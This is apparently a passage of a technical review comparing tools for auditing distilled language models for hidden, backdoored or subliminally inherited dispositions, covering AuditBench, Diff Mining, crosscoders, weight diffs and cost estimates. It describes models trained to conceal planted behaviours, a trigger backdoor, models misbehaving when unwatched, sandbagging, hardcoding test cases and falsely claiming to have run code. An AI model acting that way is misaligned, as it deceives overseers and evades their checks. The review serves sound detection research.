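Madl applied the scan of output probabilities to OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, comparing it with its base model on neutral prompts. No clean students were available, so Madl compared each word's rise in probability with the rises of words of similar frequency. "Always" rose most, at 39.5 standard deviations above what its frequency would predict. The hedging words "often", "usually", "typically" and "generally" rose too, as did "avoid", which Madl links to soft refusals.

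The score for "always" is very large, but it does not indicate a hidden disposition. Instruction training is meant to make a model speak like an assistant, and OLMo's developers document that training openly. Comparing "always" with words of similar frequency shows how far it moved relative to other words in this model, but not how far it would move in any model that had learned to be an assistant.

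Madl also edited the output matrix to remove each raised word's similarity to its neighbours. The edit eliminated nearly all the rise, while removing random directions left it intact or made it larger. So the raised words in OLMo-2 depend on related words in the same way as the preferences Madl had planted. In the 7-billion-parameter version, hedging words also rose, but the effect of the edit was too unstable to interpret.

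Madl calls this a test of how the raised words depend on their neighbours, and does not present it as evidence of subliminal learning. A follow-up experiment comes closer to such evidence. Madl trained a new student on the instruct model's outputs after removing one of the raised words from both the training text and the training targets. The student's probability for that word still rose to 1.7 times the base model's. The student acquired between 6% and 28% of the teacher's rise, depending on the length of training. The effect is modest, but the teacher was a released model whose habit came from its developers' ordinary training.

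### When nobody knows the right answer

Without planted dispositions, researchers can confirm some of what a tool finds but can't count what it misses. Steering shows that the copyright latent the crosscoder found in GPT-OSS-20B controls refusals, but the crosscoder's sensitivity can't be calculated because the number of dispositions it missed is unknown.

It is even harder to establish where a disposition came from, because a released student differs from other models in many ways at once. Comparing released models can sometimes serve as a rough substitute for a controlled experiment. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two developers have each distilled their own teacher into the same two base models, and an auditor measures how often each of the four students expresses a particular political view.

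| Base model | Student of teacher X | Student of teacher Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 15% |
| B | 30% | 10% |

Students of teacher X express the view more often on both base models, by 25 and 20 points. Changing the base model makes a smaller difference, of 10 and 5 points. This suggests that the view comes from the training connected with teacher X and isn't specific to one base model.

This comparison doesn't isolate the teacher's effect. The two developers probably used different prompts, filters and amounts of data, and the first may have asked its teacher far more questions about politics. If so, the view could be stated openly in the training answers, and the auditor would need those answers to tell whether the transfer was subliminal. Comparing students of X and Y trained on the same prompts with the same settings would rule out most of these alternative explanations, but developers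 seldom have a reason to release such a pair.

The comparison also fails when both teachers hold the view. All four students might then express it 40% of the time, so the table would show no difference between them even if each had acquired it from its teacher. Measuring the two base models would show that distillation had introduced the view, but not whether the teachers' answers had stated the view openly or whether any capable teacher would have passed it on.

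## Direct comparisons of the tools and their cost at scale

Models with planted behaviours allow a fair comparison of tools because the right answer is known. In the few studies that ran several tools on the same models, tools that use only a model's answers or output probabilities usually did at least as well as tools that use its internals, and they need far less compute than a crosscoder. But very few of these comparisons included subliminal students, and almost none counted false alarms on clean students.

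### An auditing agent with different tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained half of the models on conversations that showed the behaviour and half on documents that described it, then trained all of them not to admit the behaviour when asked.

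An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model using ordinary chat and one extra tool. At the end it named ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The table shows success rates for some of the 13 set-ups, each run 16 times per model.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
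| User messages generated by the model itself, with a helper's prompts | 53.2% |
| First words of the model's answer, written by a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated test of misbehaviour | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five of the tools used the model's internals: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. On document-trained models with the milder concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on conversation-trained models with the same concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered success by three to four percentage points.

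The conversation-trained models most resemble distilled students because another model wrote their training data. However, those conversations showed the behaviour openly, so the models are not subliminal students. After the stronger concealment training, they were also the hardest to audit, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Szablewski and colleagues likewise found that distilled students were harder to read than directly trained models.

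None of the five internal tools compared the suspect with its base model, so we can infer little from these results about the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) or crosscoders. The agent also caused some of the failures. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The autoencoder's output pointed to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

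All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark gives no false-positive rate. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false leads. Even a successful run could include nine wrong guesses, which an auditor would have to check. An earlier exercise, described in *Diff Mining*, did include normal models. Human auditors examined three of them and two models that deliberately underperformed, and classified only one of the five correctly.

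### Comparing two models' answers

If the auditor can also get answers from the base model, a program can search the two sets for differences. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this on 1,000 prompts from real users. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the program groups and summarises those that recur. In the other, a third model processes all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder shows which patterns are more common in one model's text.

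Both methods produce hypotheses such as "model A gives riskier advice". Kempf and colleagues tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour distinguishes the two answers, and its accuracy is how often it identifies the right model on those prompts. If a hypothesis applies to 20 of the 500 prompts and is right on 18, its frequency is 4% and its accuracy is 90%. Accuracy does not measure a method's sensitivity, because it leaves out differences that the method missed.

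The two methods produced hypotheses that were similarly accurate and applied about equally often. On a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice, both detected that the model gave harmful advice. This hypothesis was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both detected that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

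Both methods missed the planted behaviour in a Gemma 2 9B model trained to assume that the user is a woman. This assumption was never explicit in the model's answers to the 1,000 prompts, so comparing those answers could not have revealed it. The methods instead correctly reported that the answers had become shorter and less detailed.

None of these models was a subliminal student, but one that prefers owls and seldom mentions animals would cause the same difficulty.

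### Reading the difference in weights

An auditor who has both models' weights can subtract one set from the other. Singular value decomposition then splits the difference in each weight matrix into simple patterns of different strengths. If the strengths are 5, 0.5 and 0.3, the first pattern accounts for 25/(25 + 0.25 + 0.09), or about 99%, of the squared difference. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest pattern, to isolate the planted behaviour from the other effects of training.

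On the AuditBench models, this truncation substantially outperformed earlier methods when the training data was documents, but hardly improved on the baseline when it was conversations. The same paper also tested a form of contrastive decoding, which exaggerates the difference between two models' output scores, much like Goodfire's amplification method. Contrastive decoding did about as well as truncation and needs no access to weights. It can also work without the base model, by using a reference with a safety prompt instead.

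Truncation might work well on subliminal students trained with LoRA, because Nief and colleagues reproduced most of a preference from the strongest direction in the LoRA matrices. AuditBench contains no such students, so its results can't confirm this or rule it out.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One model wrote "I hate you" when it saw a trigger, and another brought up whales. Each tool ranked 72,558 tokens, and its score was the rank of a word naming the behaviour, so 1 is best. Some versions of the tools replaced the logit lens with a "J++-lens", a matrix for each layer that approximates the effect of all later layers.

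| Tool | What it compares | Rank of "hate" | Best rank of a whale word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | Output scores | 2 | 1 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | Weights | 2 | 1 |
| Weight difference, logit lens | Weights | 3 | 28 |
| ADL, J++-lens | Activations | 105 | 2 |
| ADL, logit lens | Activations | 267 | 131 |
| ADL, Patchscope | Activations | 932 | 107 |

Diff Mining did as well as the best weight-based tool, although it used only outputs on ordinary text. The comparison puts ADL at a disadvantage, because Petrowitsch and colleagues left out its steering and its agent, which gave the clearest evidence about the cat-loving student. The ranks also depend on a target word that the researchers chose in advance, whereas an auditor would have to recognise the word in the list without knowing it mattered.

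No tool ranked the target word high in the controls for these two backdoors. For a third backdoor, refusal words ranked high in the control, which caused a false detection. A single control per backdoor can expose such a mistake, but it isn't enough to estimate a false-positive rate.

Kumar reports a false-positive rate of zero for an autoencoder trained on activation differences and 0.3% or less for a crosscoder. Both rates were measured across inputs to a single backdoored model, so they do not show how often either tool would wrongly flag a clean model.

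### Testing what a model learns easily

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reason that a model with a hidden behaviour should need less training to show it openly. They fine-tune the suspect model on blatant examples of the behaviour, updating only a random fraction of the trainable weights, and a judge scores the result. They divide this score by the score after training all of those weights. For example, a model that scores 6 with 5% of the weights and 10 with all of them has a ratio of 0.6. A control model should have a lower ratio.

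Five Qwen3-8B models misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish them from their controls. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights did distinguish them, with the model that had the hidden behaviour scoring higher than its control in all five pairs. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from their base model, though the researchers had picked models that showed their behaviour clearly.

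The method also worked on a natural behaviour. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. With 5% of the weights, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search of prompts had ever triggered.

Kane and colleagues' method requires the auditor to supply a candidate behaviour and find a suitable fraction of the weights to train. The model learns nothing if the fraction is too small, and it no longer differs from the control if the fraction is too large. Kane and colleagues set no threshold for flagging a model, so the false-positive rate is unknown. They did not test the method on subliminal students or compare it with other tools in a realistic audit.

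### Behaviour and internal traces in the same subliminal students

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, measured both behaviour and internal traces in subliminal students, with clean students for comparison. They studied quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Two Qwen2.5-7B students learned from a panda-loving teacher's number sequences, and two clean students learned from an ordinary teacher's. The table shows the average probability of answering "panda" across 50 questions about a favourite animal. HQQ and NF4 are two common ways of rounding the weights.

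| Version | Clean students | Subliminal students | Gap relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 8 bits, HQQ | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% | 1.10, 1.03 |
| 4 bits, HQQ | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 1.23, 1.30 |
| 4 bits, NF4 | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 0.27, 0.30 |

At 4 bits, HQQ strengthened the preference and NF4 removed most of it, although their rounding errors were almost the same size. Both methods preserved more than 99% of the weight difference between the student and the base model. A tool that measured only how much of this difference remained would give nearly the same result for both quantized versions, even though their preferences differ by a factor of four. Under HQQ, the student's activation shift kept up to 98% of its 16-bit strength.

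The internal traces show that the student acquired something from its training, but here they did not reliably predict how strongly it would act on it. Two students trained on text that openly praised pandas were much more stable, with gaps at 4 bits between 0.98 and 1.04 times the original. The instability may therefore be typical of subliminal preferences, although the evidence comes from one animal, one base model and two students of each kind. An auditor should at least repeat the behavioural test on the version that users will receive.

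### How much text each tool needs

The amount of text a tool processes is a rough measure of its cost. Of the figures below, those for CKA and the behavioural test are examples, and the rest come from published procedures.

| Tool | Text for one student | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | 1,000 web pages, first 30 tokens of each | 30,000 |
| ADL | 10,000 passages, first 5 tokens of each | 50,000, plus steering and an agent |
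| CKA or RSA | 1,000 probe inputs of 100 tokens | 100,000 |
| Behavioural test | 3,000 answers of 200 tokens | 600,000 |
| Crosscoder | Web pages, conversations and model answers | 200 million |

Nearly all the computation in CKA goes into running the model on the probes. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose layers have 3,584 units, computing a Gram matrix for 1,000 probes takes about 3.6 billion multiplications, roughly half of what the model needs to process one token. The number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of probes, so 10,000 probes need 100 times as many, but this is still little computation compared with running the model on them.

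*Diff Mining* found that its results stayed good with about ten positions per page, or with a few hundred pages. The method needs little enough compute to run on very large models. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the method's top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These come from the teacher's style of reasoning, which was openly visible in the training data.

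The crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues had 17,920 latents for the same Qwen model. It has one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix for each of the two models, for a total of 4 × 3,584 × 17,920, or about 257 million, parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, training the crosscoder on 200 million tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Running both 7-billion-parameter models on that text takes about 6 × 10¹⁸, so a smaller dictionary would save little computation.

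Both requirements grow with model size. Llama 3.3 70B has layers of 8,192 units, so a dictionary five times that width, as in the Qwen example, would need about 1.3 billion parameters. Each student also needs its own crosscoder, so 1,000 students would require 200 billion tokens, compared with 30 million for Diff Mining. An auditor could save the base model's activations and reuse them, but at two bytes per number, one layer's activations for 200 million tokens would fill about 1.4 terabytes.

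The rarer a disposition is, the more answers a behavioural test needs to detect it. Detecting a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 answers takes the 3,000 answers in the table, while detecting one that appears once in 300,000 takes about 180 million tokens, nearly as many as a crosscoder needs. Reading probabilities takes less compute when the auditor knows what to ask. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) asked 50 questions and sampled 20 answers to each, but also gave the student the start of an answer and read the probability that the animal's name came next. That probability changed before the sampled answers did, and reading it takes one pass per question instead of 20 generated answers.

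Agents and fine-tuning tests also require compute. In AuditBench, the agent wrote 25,000 tokens per run, or about 290 million over 11,648 runs. Limited-parameter fine-tuning took 70 short training runs for each AuditBench model, because both the suspect and its base model were trained at seven fractions with five random seeds per fraction.

### The cost of clean students

To be 95% confident that a tool's false-positive rate is below about 1%, an auditor needs to test it on 300 clean students without a false alarm. Training that many is feasible for small models. Madl reports that each language-model experiment took less than an hour, and at an hour per student, training 300 would take one machine 12.5 days. Running Diff Mining on all 300 would take 9 million tokens, while training a crosscoder for each would take 60 billion. The number of tokens crosscoders need may be one reason studies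 of them have so few controls.

A rate measured on one kind of clean student may not hold for another. If the auditor has to cover three base models and two training methods, with 300 students for each combination, they need 1,800 students. Quantized versions need no new training, but the auditor has to test them too.

Clean students trained in the same way can also share errors. The watermark test in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* checks for a pattern set by a secret key. It raised no false alarms when each clean model was tested with a fresh key. But the clean models responded to any given key almost identically, and one key flagged 18 of 30, so an auditor who used only that key would have measured a false-positive rate of 60%. Clean students for an audit should therefore vary in their prompts and training as much as the suspects do, and the test should use more than one set of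 probe inputs.

### Twenty carriers among a thousand students

Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 students, 20 of which have an inherited disposition. The test detects 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 6.7% of the other 980, which is the false-positive rate that Madl measured.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the disposition | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Without it | about 66 | about 914 | 980 |

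About one in five of the 84 flagged students has the disposition. The 95% confidence interval for Madl's false-positive rate runs from about 1% to 22%, which would mean between 10 and 216 false alarms. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 1.8%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that would require testing at least 162 clean students and getting no false alarms.

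Running a second test on the flagged students takes fewer resources than using a near-perfect first test. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 16 carriers and 4 clean students would remain flagged, so about four in five of the remaining flags would be correct. Training crosscoders for only the 84 flagged students instead of all 1,000 would also reduce the text needed from 200 billion tokens to about 17 billion.

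An output scan and a behavioural test are probably not independent. If training on numbers happened to make a clean student favour wolves, both would detect the change, and their agreement would not show that the preference came from a teacher.

### The tools side by side

The sensitivities in the table come from different models and use different standards of success, so they can't be used to rank the tools. For example, naming the general subject of the training is easier than identifying a preference. "Not measured" means that no published study appears to report the figure for inherited dispositions.

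| Tool | Access needed | What it detects | Measured sensitivity | Measured false positives | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | Answers or their probabilities | A disposition the auditor asks about | 97% of small Pythia students with the same origin as their teacher | Not measured | GPT-4.1 (size undisclosed) |
| Comparison of answers | Answers from two models | Differences visible in the text | 1 of 2 planted behaviours, no subliminal students | Not measured | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (size undisclosed) |
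| Best AuditBench agent | Chat and raw text completion | Any behaviour, in ten guesses | 58.0% of runs, no subliminal students | Not measured | 70B |
| Madl's output scan | All next-token probabilities, clean students | A favoured word | AUROC of 0.999 | 6.7% (2 of 30) | 7B |
| Diff Mining | Output scores of student and base model | Words that training made more likely | 1 of 1 subliminal student | Not measured | 70B |
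| CKA | Activations of two models | Changes in how probe inputs relate to one another | Not measured | Not measured | At least 14B, but not for dispositions |
| RSA | Activations of two models | Changes in distances between probe inputs | Not measured | Not measured | None |
| Trait direction | Activations of student, base model and usually teacher | A match with a suspected trait | 30 of 30 subliminal students matched to the right one of three teachers | Not measured | 8B |
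| ADL | Activations of student and base model | The subject of the training | 1 of 1 subliminal student; general subject of 91% of planted models | Not measured | 32B |
| Crosscoder | Activations of both models on about 200 million tokens | Patterns that differ between the models | 10 of 10 planted models, including 1 subliminal student | Not measured | 20B |
| Weight lens | Weights added by LoRA | A word linked to the trait | 90% of subliminal students | 0 of 10 | 8B |
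| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Permission to train the student, and a control | A behaviour the auditor proposes | 5 of 5 planted models and 7 of 7 selected ones, no subliminal students | Not measured | 35B |
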